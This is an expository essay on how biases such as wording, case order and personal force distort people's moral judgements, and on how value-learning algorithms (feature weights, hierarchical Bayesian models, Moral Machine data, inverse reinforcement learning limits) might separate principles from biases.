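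Differences between people also suggest that emotion plays a modest role. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports that, in three large samples, people who accepted sacrificing someone in both a personal and an impersonal dilemma felt less concern for others' suffering, by their own account, than everyone else. Yet those who rejected both sacrifices did not report especially high concern. Low concern may make people more willing to sacrifice someone, but most people who refuse don't seem to do so because their concern is unusually high.

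### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording has a clearer effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when the programmes were described in terms of lives saved and 22% when they were described in terms of deaths.

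Each person saw only one version, so these figures don't show how many individuals would change their answer. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 50% of people would choose differently in the two versions. The share could be as high as 94% if nobody preferred the certain option in both, because some people would then switch in the opposite direction to the majority.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. In studies that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results again seemed to be missing. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28), but the effect did not disappear, as the effect of disgust had. It was similar for students and non-students, and for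 online and in-person experiments.

About 85% of the effect sizes come from the disease problem or close variants of it, which limits what we can learn from them about moral principles. People in these scenarios mostly choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, so their attitude to risk may be what changes. The effect also seems smaller in other scenarios. The original problem and its variants had average effects of about 0.54, compared with 0.46 for everything other than the original. A rough calculation from these averages, which ignores how precise each study was, puts the effect in the remaining scenarios at about 0.3 before any correction. However, McDonald and colleagues cite a 1996 study of trolley cases in which more people agreed to act when the text referred to saving than when it referred to killing.

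The other limitation is that the two wordings may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. She could then prefer the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other without contradicting herself. But if two descriptions really are equivalent and her verdict changes between them, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

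### Philosophers and the order of cases

People's judgement of a case may also depend on which case came before it. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of cases about acting and failing to act, about means and side effects, and about moral luck (whether an agent is more to blame when careless conduct happens to cause harm). Order affected all three groups to a similar degree. For example, people who judged the push case first tended to judge the switch case more like it, probably because they had just condemned a killing that saved five people and then tried to be consistent.

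After judging the cases, the philosophers also said whether they accepted general principles, such as the one distinguishing means from side effects, and the order of the cases substantially affected their answers. This makes reflective endorsement harder to measure, because someone who accepts a principle after seeing Switch first might have rejected it if she had seen Footbridge first.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more thought would help. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Neither step reduced the order effects or the effects of wording in a version of the disease problem. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue were no less affected. People who learn something about one case from seeing another should still end up with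 the same principle whichever they saw first, which is a reason to doubt that these shifts are learning.

Philosophers come close to Rawls's description of a competent judge, at least in their intelligence and their experience of looking for reasons on both sides. A developer therefore can't expect to eliminate order effects by hiring experts to label the data.

### How these effects compare with the principles

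Wording has an effect comparable in size to that of a principle. Its uncorrected average effect of 0.50 is slightly larger than the 0.41 that Feltz and May found for the means/side-effect distinction when contact didn't also vary, and than the 0.40 for personal force alone. Both meta-analytic averages measure differences between separate groups, so they are roughly comparable. The corrected average of 0.22 suggests a weaker effect of wording, but Feltz and May included unpublished studies and McDonald and colleagues didn't, so part of the contrast may come from how each team handled missing results. Incidental disgust has a smaller effect than any well-supported principle.

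These averages also come from different kinds of stories. Rewording the disease problem can change which option most people choose, but no one has shown that rewording alone would make most people approve of the push in Footbridge.

### Random noise and shared bias

People sometimes change their moral judgements for no identifiable reason. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only their order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

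If such changes are random, a developer can reduce their effect by asking more people. When n people rate a case,

average rating = average settled view + shared bias + random error of about σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors. With σ at 1, the random error is about 0.2 for 25 people and 0.01 for 10,000. If the wording pushes everyone's rating up by 0.22, the shared bias is 0.22 in both samples. Asking more people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

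The same is true of majority votes. Suppose 11 people have the same settled view of a case, but each departs from it 15% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that most of them depart from it at once is about 0.3%. But in the disease problem, a developer who describes the programmes in terms of deaths will find a large majority for the gamble no matter how many people she asks.

Noise can still distort the strength of a pattern. Suppose that, on reflection, 90% of people would approve of one act and 10% would approve of another, but everyone gives the opposite of their reflective answer 15% of the time. The developer will observe 78% and 22% approval. She would correctly identify the majority view on each act but underestimate the gap between them. Asking each person several times would show how noisy the answers are.

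Experimenters can turn some shared biases into something closer to noise. If each participant sees the cases in a random order, no single order affects all the answers. Likewise, half the participants can read about lives saved and the other half about deaths. The combined average may still be wrong, because it lies between two answers that may both be wrong, but it doesn't depend on which version the developer happened to write.

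Minimal pairs also protect against bias. If the same wording raises the ratings of both Evan and Dennis by 0.22, the difference between their ratings stays the same. Estimates of how much a feature matters can therefore be more reliable than the verdicts they come from. This fails when the bias affects only one half of the pair, for example when every push is described graphically and every switch blandly.

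## How can a bias in moral judgement be told apart from a principle?

People judge Joe more harshly for pushing a man off the footbridge with a pole than for using a nearby switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Their judgements therefore follow a principle about personal force, as Cushman and colleagues define a principle. Yet few would say that a killing is worse because the killer's own muscles moved the victim. Experimenters can establish that a feature changes moral judgements without knowing whether it should.

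### The debunking argument

A debunking argument undermines a belief by explaining its origin in a way that gives no reason to think it true. The philosopher Peter Singer used one against verdicts like the one on Footbridge in *Ethics and intuitions* (2005). For most of human history, he argued, people lived in small groups and could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they developed fast emotional reactions to that kind of violence. Singer saw no moral significance in whether a killer uses a method that was possible a million years ago or one that became possible only two centuries ago. Greene has defended a similar argument for many years. Applied to personal force, it runs:

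1. People judge the push more harshly than the trapdoor because the push involves personal force.
2. Personal force is morally irrelevant.
3. So the difference between the two judgements does not support a principle on which the push is worse.

The first premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is good. *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), circulated as work in progress, reports that 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand and 33% approved of pushing him with a pole. When he was dropped through a trapdoor instead, 59% approved if the switch was next to him and 63% if it was elsewhere.

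A developer who accepts this conclusion learns that the push and the trapdoor deserve the same verdict, but not whether to raise the rating of one or lower the rating of the other. Both could be wrong for the same reason, such as using the man as a means.

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) separates this argument from several weaker ones. One is that the verdict on the push can be dismissed because an emotion produced it, but emotions may be a way of noticing what matters. Another is that the emotion is an unreliable mental shortcut. Psychologists can say this about shortcuts in logic problems because they know the right answers, but the right answers in ethics are in dispute. A third is that the reaction can be dismissed because it evolved, but people's concern for outcomes and their ability to do mathematics presumably evolved too.

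### Does the psychology add anything?

Berker's main objection is that the second premise is itself a moral intuition, which no experiment could establish. He argues that once we have that premise, neuroscience adds nothing further, and the argument would be just as plausible without any reference to emotion, brain regions or evolution. It would depend only on which features people respond to and whether those features are morally relevant.

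He also doubts that both premises will stay plausible once someone identifies the feature precisely. Most people agree that killing at close range is no worse than killing at a distance. But Greene's original definition of a "personal" harm required, among other things, the agent to create a new threat to the victim, and creating a threat is much less obviously irrelevant.

Greene replies with an example about juries. Research shows that the defendant's race affects decisions in capital cases. This doesn't prove that any decision is unfair unless we add that race ought to make no difference, which no experiment could establish. It would still be absurd to say that the research adds nothing. Greene thinks the argument about personal force has the same structure, and that its moral premise doesn't beg the question because almost everyone accepts it, whatever their moral theory.

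For personal force, this is a good reply. Without experiments, we wouldn't know whether people were responding to force, touch or distance, and we have to identify a feature before we can judge whether it is morally relevant. Berker is right that brain scans contribute little here, and Greene largely agrees, since he says his argument doesn't depend on neuroscience. It rests on a moral premise and ordinary ratings of carefully matched stories.

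Critics can reply that the jury research only helps people apply a value they already hold. Greene used the case of consensual incest between adults to argue that science can challenge values too, and *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) developed the argument further. In his example, Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, fell in love as adults and take precautions against having children. Greene concludes that we shouldn't condemn them if people's aversion to incest evolved to prevent genetic disease, the couple's relationship carries no such risk, and there is no other reason to condemn it.

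Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects that the origin of the aversion to incest makes no difference. If we can find a good reason to condemn all incest, an evolutionary explanation of the aversion doesn't weaken that reason. Without a good reason, we should probably stop condemning it, whatever the aversion's function.

Lott assumes that an inclination to condemn something does not by itself justify condemning it. That is reasonable for a philosopher who is asking for a justification, but a developer who collects verdicts treats those inclinations as evidence. Learning what caused a verdict can give her a reason to trust it less, as learning that a thermometer was in direct sunlight would, even though it doesn't tell her what the right verdict is.

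### From one bias to a whole moral theory

Greene thinks that people make a mistake about pushing, and that the evidence also favours consequentialism, the view that only outcomes ultimately matter, over deontology, the view that duties and rights limit what people may do to bring about good outcomes. A person who only counts deaths would judge all four versions of Footbridge alike, so counting deaths can't produce the effect of personal force. Greene attributes the effect to automatic emotional reactions, which he thinks deontologists depend on.

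Berker responds that deontologists can make debunking arguments too. They can say that people who only count deaths fail to respond to something important, such as the fact that the one and the five are separate persons and not parts of a total. The two sides are then back to disagreeing about which features matter.

Greene answers that people reach the two kinds of judgement differently. Those who favour the greater number know why they do, he says, whereas people follow deontological patterns without being able to explain them. The study he cites only half supports this. Cushman and colleagues found that people could rarely justify the distinction between means and side effects, but could usually justify the one between acting and failing to act, which is just as characteristic of deontology.

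In his 2014 article, Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. As Lott explains the argument, automatic reactions work well only if evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them through trial and error. It would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to handle unfamiliar problems reliably, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning for those. Greene takes it as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar if it results from recent cultural developments, or if people who agree on the facts still disagree about it. He thinks the trolley cases are unfamiliar problems of this kind.

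This advice is too general to identify particular biases. Someone who followed it would give less weight to both personal force and the means/side-effect distinction. Greene would welcome this, because he regards the distinction as a by-product of how the brain represents actions, but many moral philosophers believe that it matters. A debunking argument against the distinction would need a premise that they reject, so it would lack the broad agreement that makes the argument about personal force persuasive.

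### Force as a sign of something else

Someone who thinks the push really is worse can accept that muscular force is morally irrelevant in itself and argue that people respond to it because it accompanies something relevant.

Perhaps readers imagine the stories differently. Berker suggests that they may doubt that the push will save the five, or expect the man to resist and endanger the agent too. It would then be reasonable to judge the push more harshly, because it would be a riskier plan. Greene answers that controlling for readers' expectations narrowed the gap between Switch and Footbridge by only about 10%. This largely rules out doubts about success as the explanation. It is less conclusive about resistance, because the researchers asked about expectations only in general terms, and a reader who pictured a struggle may not have mentioned it.

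The reaction may also be suited to ordinary life. Outside experiments, a person who shoves someone usually means to hurt them, and the harm is more certain than when someone presses a button. People who condemn shoves may therefore be following a sound principle about intention, with the shove as a usually reliable sign of it. The Footbridge text already states what the agent intends and what will happen, so the shove adds no information. The extra harshness would be a mistake about this case, but the principle behind it could still be correct. A developer would then want the AI's principles to take account of intention but not of physical force.

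The experiments give this idea mixed support. Greene and colleagues found that force mattered when the agent used the victim as a means, but not when the harm was a side effect. If people used force only to infer intention, it should matter least in the first case, where the intention is already clear. People may instead be reacting to the combination of intention and force that is typical of an attack. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers also asked whether throwing something counts as personal force, and whether pulling is the same as pushing.

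Berker proposes further cases in which the agent forces the man off the bridge with a knife, threatens his family or tricks him into stepping backwards. If people condemned these as strongly as the push, muscular force would not fully explain their judgements. Greene replies that this wouldn't contradict his claim, which is only that force has an effect. But such a result would make the second premise harder to assess. If force is one example of a broader feature, such as taking direct control of another person, we need to know whether that feature is irrelevant too.

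The participant in the 2006 study who could no longer justify her view of pulling and pushing thought instead that she had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". On her account, the effect of contact was an error in applying the action principle, so she could reject her verdict and still accept the principle.

### One set of verdicts, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal version of the difficulty. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what a person wants from what she does. Their model of a person has two parts. The reward function R says how good each action is in each situation, and the planner p turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and errors. The system sees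 only the behaviour, called the policy π, and has to find a pair for which

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose Ana approves of an act exactly when

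(lives saved − lives lost) − 5f > 0

where f is 1 if the agent uses personal force and 0 otherwise. She approves of the trapdoor, which scores 5 − 1 = 4, and rejects the push, which scores 4 − 5 = −1. She would approve of a push that saved ten people, since 10 − 1 − 5 = 4. At least four pairs of values and planner fit her verdicts:

| What Ana values | How she gets from values to verdicts |
|---|---|
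| Net lives saved, minus 5 for personal force | She approves if the value is positive |
| Net lives saved, and nothing else | She mistakenly subtracts 5 for personal force, then approves if the result is positive |
| Nothing | She follows the formula out of habit |
| Net lives lost, plus 5 for personal force | She approves if the value is negative |

Personal force is one of Ana's values in the first row and a bias in the second. In the last row, her values are the reverse of those in the first, and she consistently acts against them. All four rows give the same verdict on every possible dilemma, so a developer couldn't decide between them even if she knew all of Ana's verdicts.

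When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that fits Ana's policy can be used to compute the policy, by applying the planner to the values. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short addition to the policy is enough to produce the third row, in which Ana values nothing. Writing K for complexity, we get

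K(habit, no values) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + a small constant

So the third row is always among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the values and the planner takes very little code, so the fourth row is about as simple as the first, and a preference for simplicity can't even distinguish Ana's values from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider sensible is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to describe exactly where and how far a person's judgement goes wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. To describe that bias fully, one would have to explain the difference and specify how strongly the bias affects each person. Armstrong and Mindermann offer their claim about complexity as a conjecture, because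 a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem.

The result about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but in any ordinary language operations such as reversing a sign are short. The uncertainty could also lead an AI to perform badly. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the AI does, it will fall short of the best result on some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

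This is close to Berker's objection to Greene. We know from the experiments that Ana subtracts 5 for a push. But to call the subtraction a bias, we also need a premise about what she values or ought to value, and we can't get that premise from her verdicts.

Looking at how a person reaches her decisions might help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and chooses to stay in. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the better one. Her decision is the same either way. If we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards alone or from Bob's confident manner, and we knew what each part of her thinking represented, we could tell which she wanted. Greene takes this kind of approach when he appeals to dual-process theory. But even if we found that an automatic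 reaction makes Ana subtract 5, we still wouldn't know whether the reaction expresses her values or interferes with them.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

People routinely judge each other to be biased, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A developer would have to build some of these in. Here is what a few candidates would imply about Ana:

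| Assumption | Is the subtraction for personal force a value or a bias? |
|---|---|
| People follow their values, apart from random errors | A value, because she applies it consistently |
| People's considered answers are closer to their values than their first reactions | A bias if she rejects it after thinking it over, otherwise a value |
| Two descriptions of the same act have the same value | Undecided, because the push and the trapdoor are different acts |
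| Only welfare, consent, intention and the like can matter morally | A bias |

The first assumption is common in inverse reinforcement learning. It rules out the last two rows of Ana's table, where she has no values or acts against them. But it also treats every systematic bias as a value, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's errors are often systematic. The second assumption can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same verdicts, so a developer's choice of assumption may determine whether her system penalises a push. The last assumption is the most direct, but it requires the developer to decide in advance much of what she hoped to learn.

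### Testing for bias

Five tests could help with the decision, although each relies on an assumption of this kind.

The simplest test for bias is to change something that plainly can't matter morally, such as the order of the cases or a smell in the room. If people's verdicts change, a bias is affecting them. The test depends on people agreeing that the feature is irrelevant, as they usually do about smells. It is less useful for disputed features such as personal force, whose relevance is the question at issue. A judgement that is sensitive to order can still be informative, just as a slightly faulty scale can still be used to tell a child from an adult.

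Rewording a pair of scenarios tests whether people respond to the feature that differs between them or to a particular phrase. The effect of personal force has persisted in translation into many languages, whereas the difference between the two looping-track cases disappeared in one study that matched the wording more closely. The test assumes that rewording doesn't change the meaning. Its main weakness is that a stable bias passes it easily. If everyone judged pushing more harshly because of a reaction they couldn't defend, they would still do so however the scenarios were worded.

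People who judge both cases side by side can notice an inconsistency in their verdicts. Hauser and colleagues found a gap of 16 percentage points for the looping track, so at least 16% of the people who judged both versions in one session should have given different verdicts if they responded like everyone else, but only 5.8% did. Some people may have realised that the distinction didn't matter, or they may only have wanted to look consistent. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, because someone can remove a gap by condemning both acts or by approving of both. Comparison can also create a gap, since a participant who sees two nearly identical stories may assume that the one difference is supposed to matter.

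A more direct test is whether people endorse the principle on reflection. This assumes that reflection brings people closer to their values, which is doubtful if their answer depends on what they have just read, as it did for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. People may also invent a justification for what they have already said, or reject a principle because it sounds bad when stated bluntly.

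The 2006 study is the best evidence here on what people endorse, though Cushman and colleagues asked for justifications rather than endorsement. For the contact pairs, people could usually name the contact. But in 32% of cases they said they had made a mistake or relied on facts that weren't in the story (10% for action pairs), and in 13% they denied any moral difference (2% for action pairs). Cushman and colleagues infer that people judged the contact pairs intuitively, worked out the principle afterwards and then often rejected it.

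This supports treating contact as a bias, though less strongly than the paper's summary suggests. Most people neither denied the difference nor blamed a mistake. The denial rate was higher for the means/side-effect distinction, at 17%, but that figure is harder to interpret because many of those people may not have identified the distinction, and so could not have rejected it as a principle. People who recognised contact as the difference and still refused to defend it came closer to what reflective endorsement is meant to test.

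The last test is whether a judgement coheres with the person's other judgements. In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a person seeks this coherence by adjusting her judgements and principles to each other. In the narrow version, she considers only her own judgements and the principles that best fit them. In the wide version, she also considers rival moral theories, the arguments for them and relevant facts, including facts about why people judge as they do.

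Narrow reflective equilibrium can preserve a bias. If Ana penalises every push, the set of principles that best fits her judgements will include a penalty for pushing. She would notice a problem only if this penalty clashed with something else she believed, for instance that a murderer who uses a machine is no better than one who uses his hands. Wide reflective equilibrium also includes the debunking argument among the considerations. According to Berker, the philosopher Folke Tersman defended the wide version in 2008 on the grounds that if some intuitions prove unreliable, the method can take that into account.

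Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, says that we shouldn't use reflective equilibrium to test moral theories at all. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* takes a middle position, arguing that experiments justify giving intuitions a modest role but don't justify abandoning the method. Reflective equilibrium assumes that people's starting judgements deserve some initial trust. It doesn't guarantee a single answer, since two people who start from different judgements may each reach a coherent but different view. Armstrong and Mindermann list it among the attempts to identify people's values that remain "underdefined and disputed", and no one could yet program it without making further choices about how much weight to give each consideration.

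### Applying the tests

The table applies the tests to three features of cases and to two influences from how researchers present the cases. Where the studies don't test personal force directly, the table uses the results for contact.

| Influence | Is it plainly irrelevant? | Does it survive rewording? | Does it remain when the same people judge both cases? | Do people endorse it? | Does it fit their other judgements? | Provisional status |
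|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing and allowing | No | Mostly, but not in every Russian comparison | Yes, though it vanished for some offences when people rated the acts first | Mostly; 2% denied any difference | Yes; it extends to theft and littering | Probably a principle |
| Means and side effect | No | In most stories, but not reliably for the looping track | Yes, but very few people distinguished the looping-track cases | Unclear; 17% denied any difference and few could state it | Partly; it is weak or absent for some offences | Disputed |
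| Personal force | Almost everyone says so | Yes, though in few stories | Yes, in five of six contact pairs | Many seem reluctant; 13% denied that contact mattered | Poorly; it seems to matter only for harm used as a means | Probably a bias, or a sign of something relevant |
| Wording | Yes, if the descriptions are equivalent | No | It shouldn't, once a person sees that the descriptions are equivalent | Hard to defend | No | Bias |
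| Order | Yes | This test doesn't apply | It can arise only when people judge several cases | Hard to defend | No | Bias |

These columns shouldn't get equal weight. Wording and order effects are biases, whatever their size, because rewording a case without changing its meaning, or moving it to a different position, gives no reason to judge it differently. Personal force does well on the tests of stability, but a bias can be stable too. The main evidence against it is that almost everyone thinks muscular effort doesn't matter in itself, and that people are reluctant to defend the effect of contact. Its poor fit with other judgements is weaker evidence, because a relevant feature may matter only when combined with another.

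The distinction between doing and allowing may owe much of its success in the tests to people's ability to name it, so the verdict on it is less secure than it looks. The tests are evidence that people accept the distinction, not that it is correct, and a consequentialist would reject it however many people endorsed it.

The most useful missing evidence about the distinction between means and side effects is a proper test of whether people endorse it. Researchers would have to explain the distinction with several examples, including some in which it forbids an act that would save many lives, and describe the best arguments on both sides. They could then ask people whether the distinction should affect their verdicts. They would also need to vary the order of the examples and repeat the question some weeks later, to check that the answers are stable.

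## How can a learning algorithm recover principles from judgements?

A developer who decides that personal force is probably a bias can remove it from her system's values only if she knows how much of people's disapproval of Footbridge comes from the force and how much comes from using the man as a means. Statisticians usually separate such effects by fitting a model with a weight for each feature. Most of the methods that researchers have tried on moral judgements are variations of this approach.

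### A weight for each feature

In the simplest model, the chance that a person judges a case permissible is

P(permissible) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x stands for one of k features and equals 1 if the case has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is a feature weight, which raises the chance of approval if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. The baseline b sets the chance of approval for a case with none of the features. The total z can be any number, and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, large positive totals give close to 100%, and large negative totals give close to 0%. To fit the model, an algorithm searches for the baseline and weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

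In an invented example, the baseline is 1.5, the weight for harm as a means is −0.5 and the weight for personal force is −1.0. Switch has neither feature, so z is 1.5 and 82% of people approve. Footbridge has both, so z is 1.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0 and 50% approve.

A developer who has verdicts on only these two cases can calculate from the 82% that the baseline is 1.5, and from the 50% that the two weights add up to −1.5. She can't determine the individual weights, because every pair with that sum fits her data perfectly. Even a weight of +1.0 for means and −2.5 for force fits, which would make using someone as a means count in an act's favour.

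A third case would separate the weights. In a lever-and-trapdoor case like the one Greene and colleagues used, the agent uses the man as a means but applies no force to him. The possible fits make very different predictions about it:

| Weight for means | Weight for force | Switch | Footbridge | Lever and trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.0 (the true weights) | 82% | 50% | 73% |
| −1.5 | 0 | 82% | 50% | 50% |
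| 0 | −1.5 | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| −0.75 | −0.75 | 82% | 50% | 68% |

Many standard algorithms would produce the last row from Switch and Footbridge alone. To avoid fitting noise, they penalize the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the two weights are equal. The even split comes entirely from this penalty, but the developer might mistake it for a discovery about morality.

A hundred verdicts on the trapdoor case would measure its approval rate to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to rule out the second row. Another 10,000 verdicts on Switch and Footbridge would not rule out any row.

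The third case helps only if the developer records force as a feature. Suppose she collects equal numbers of verdicts on all three cases but records only whether the harm was a means. Footbridge and the trapdoor case then have identical features, so the algorithm predicts their average approval, about 62%, for both. The estimated weight for means is about −1.0, twice its true size, because it includes part of the effect of force.

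The model also assumes that each feature has the same effect on z in every case, but Greene and colleagues found that force lowers ratings mainly when the harm is a means. A model with only two weights would predict 62% approval for the man who knocks someone off the footbridge on his way to the switch, though the true figure could be 82%, the same as for Switch. The developer can add a weight for the combination of means and force, but to estimate it she needs verdicts on a case that involves force and doesn't use the victim as a means. Six yes-or-no features have 64 combinations, so she can rarely test them all.

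### Setting a weight to zero

Once the developer has the true weights, she can set the weight for force to zero, which raises approval of Footbridge from 50% to 73%, the same as for the trapdoor. If her training cases had led her to put the whole effect on means, the same edit would leave Footbridge at 50%. If they had led her to put it all on force, Footbridge would rise to 82%, and the system would approve of using the man as readily as it approves of Switch.

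The edited model predicts people's verdicts less accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one can't separate values from biases using verdicts alone, so her reason for the edit has to be a moral premise.

Choosing between edits is also a moral decision, because she could instead make force irrelevant by treating every case as if it involved force. The trapdoor would then fall to 50%, matching the push, and Switch would fall to 62%. Force would make no difference in either system, but one would sacrifice people much more readily than the other.

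### Learning a person's values from her group

People weigh features differently, and few will answer enough questions for an algorithm to estimate their personal weights. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes hierarchical Bayesian learning. The learner assumes that each person's weights are scattered around an average for her group, and estimates the average and the personal weights together.

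Their model is about how much people care for one another. The weight that person i gives to the welfare of person j is

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + the sum of wᵢᵖ × fᵖ(i, j) over all principles p

Here fᵖ(i, j) is 1 if i and j stand in the relationship that principle p concerns, and 0 otherwise, and wᵢᵖ is how much that relationship matters to i. The researchers chose six relationships: being oneself, being kin, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having helped each other, and belonging to the same wider circle of cooperative people. The remaining term, φᵢⱼ, covers any other reason i has to care about j. Person i tends to choose the option that scores best under these weights, with some randomness.

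Because the weights are assigned to relationships, a learner can apply them to people it has never encountered. If Maya gives up a lot for her brother, the learner can predict that she will also favour a cousin, even if it knows nothing else about that cousin.

A simplified calculation shows how the group average helps. Suppose people in Maya's group give kin an average weight of 0.3, with a variance of 0.01 between individuals. Two of Maya's choices suggest a weight of 0.6, but single choices are unreliable, with an error variance of 0.04. The learner counts each source of evidence in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

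estimate = (2/0.04 × 0.6 + 1/0.01 × 0.3) / (2/0.04 + 1/0.01) = 0.4

After 20 choices that suggest 0.6, the estimate is 0.55. The learner starts with the group average as a sensible guess, and Maya's own choices gradually outweigh it. Until they do, the estimate makes her look more conventional than she is. If her whole group shares a bias, the average includes it, and the learner will attribute that bias even to people it has barely observed.

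Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their learner on 20 simulated agents in two groups, where it mostly observed its own kin and group. Its estimates became more accurate as the number of observed choices rose from 500 to 2,000. It quickly inferred the values of its kin and group, but its estimates for outsiders remained very uncertain. The test used no human data, and the simulated agents chose by principles on the researchers' list. The result therefore shows that the method can recover the weights when the list is complete.

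With real people, the list may be incomplete. If people favour those who live nearby, and nearness isn't on the list, the weight for kin will probably come out too high, because relatives often live close together. The φ term could absorb the effect of nearness instead, but φ is specific to two people, so the learner couldn't apply that effect to anyone else.

The same paper proposes how a learner should set its own values. The learner moves its weights towards those of the people it cares about, and adjusts them to fit its feelings for particular individuals. Someone who grows fond of one outsider will then give all outsiders more weight. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use this to explain how moral attitudes can change within a generation, as they did towards same-sex marriage. But it also lets emotional salience directly influence the principles, since a moving story about one person could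 raise the weight given to everyone like her, whether or not they deserve it.

### Weights from the Moral Machine

The largest data set for this kind of model comes from the Moral Machine, a website where people see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and choose who should die. By October 2017, it had collected over 30 million choices from more than 180 countries. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the hierarchical method to these choices in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*.

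The website has 20 characters, such as a female doctor, an old man and a dog. Kim and colleagues wrote a table that breaks the characters and their circumstances into 18 abstract features. Saving a female doctor, for example, counts as saving someone female and saving a doctor. For each option, they add up the weights of everyone it would save. They then put the difference between the two totals into the logistic function to get the chance that a respondent makes the car swerve. The model also estimates how weights vary together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, evidence about one of a respondent's weights improves the estimate of the other.

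Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They fitted the hierarchical model to the first eight answers from up to 128 people at a time, then used it to predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models: one with a weight for each character, one with a single set of abstract weights for everybody, and one that learned each person's weights separately. The hierarchical model predicted best, and kept improving as they added respondents. The model that learned each person's weights separately didn't improve, because one person's answers had no effect on its estimates for another.

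The website combines characters at random, which protects against some confounds. If old people usually crossed on red in the dilemmas, for example, a model without a feature for the signal would underestimate the value people place on old people. Randomization can't separate traits that always occur together in one character. People may save the pregnant woman because they count two lives or because they think she is especially vulnerable, and the model's weight for her combines both reasons.

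An algorithm also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never varies in its data. In every dilemma, the car kills whoever is in its path, so no one's death is a means of saving anyone else, and no one pushes anyone. The thirty million answers therefore contain no information about the two weights in the Switch and Footbridge example.

Kim and colleagues also found that people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. They suggest using response times as evidence, so that an AI could treat a slow and apparently wrong answer as a probable mistake. This might help with noise, but it wouldn't catch a bias that people act on quickly and confidently.

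### Using a neural network to find missing features

Researchers who list the features themselves will leave some out. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used a neural network to find the missing ones, working with 15.2 million Moral Machine answers about dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians.

Their starting model had 22 weights, one for each type of character plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters on the same information. Such a network can learn complicated combinations of features, but nobody can read principles off its parameters. With enough data, the network predicted judgements better than the simple model, so the simple model must have been missing something.

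The usual way to find out what is missing is to look at the cases where a model's predictions are furthest from the data. This works badly in large data sets because

average squared error against the data = average squared error against the truth + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Among millions of dilemmas, the largest errors tend to be ones where the data are unusually noisy. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the simple model disagreed with the network, which smooths out noise by learning from many similar dilemmas.

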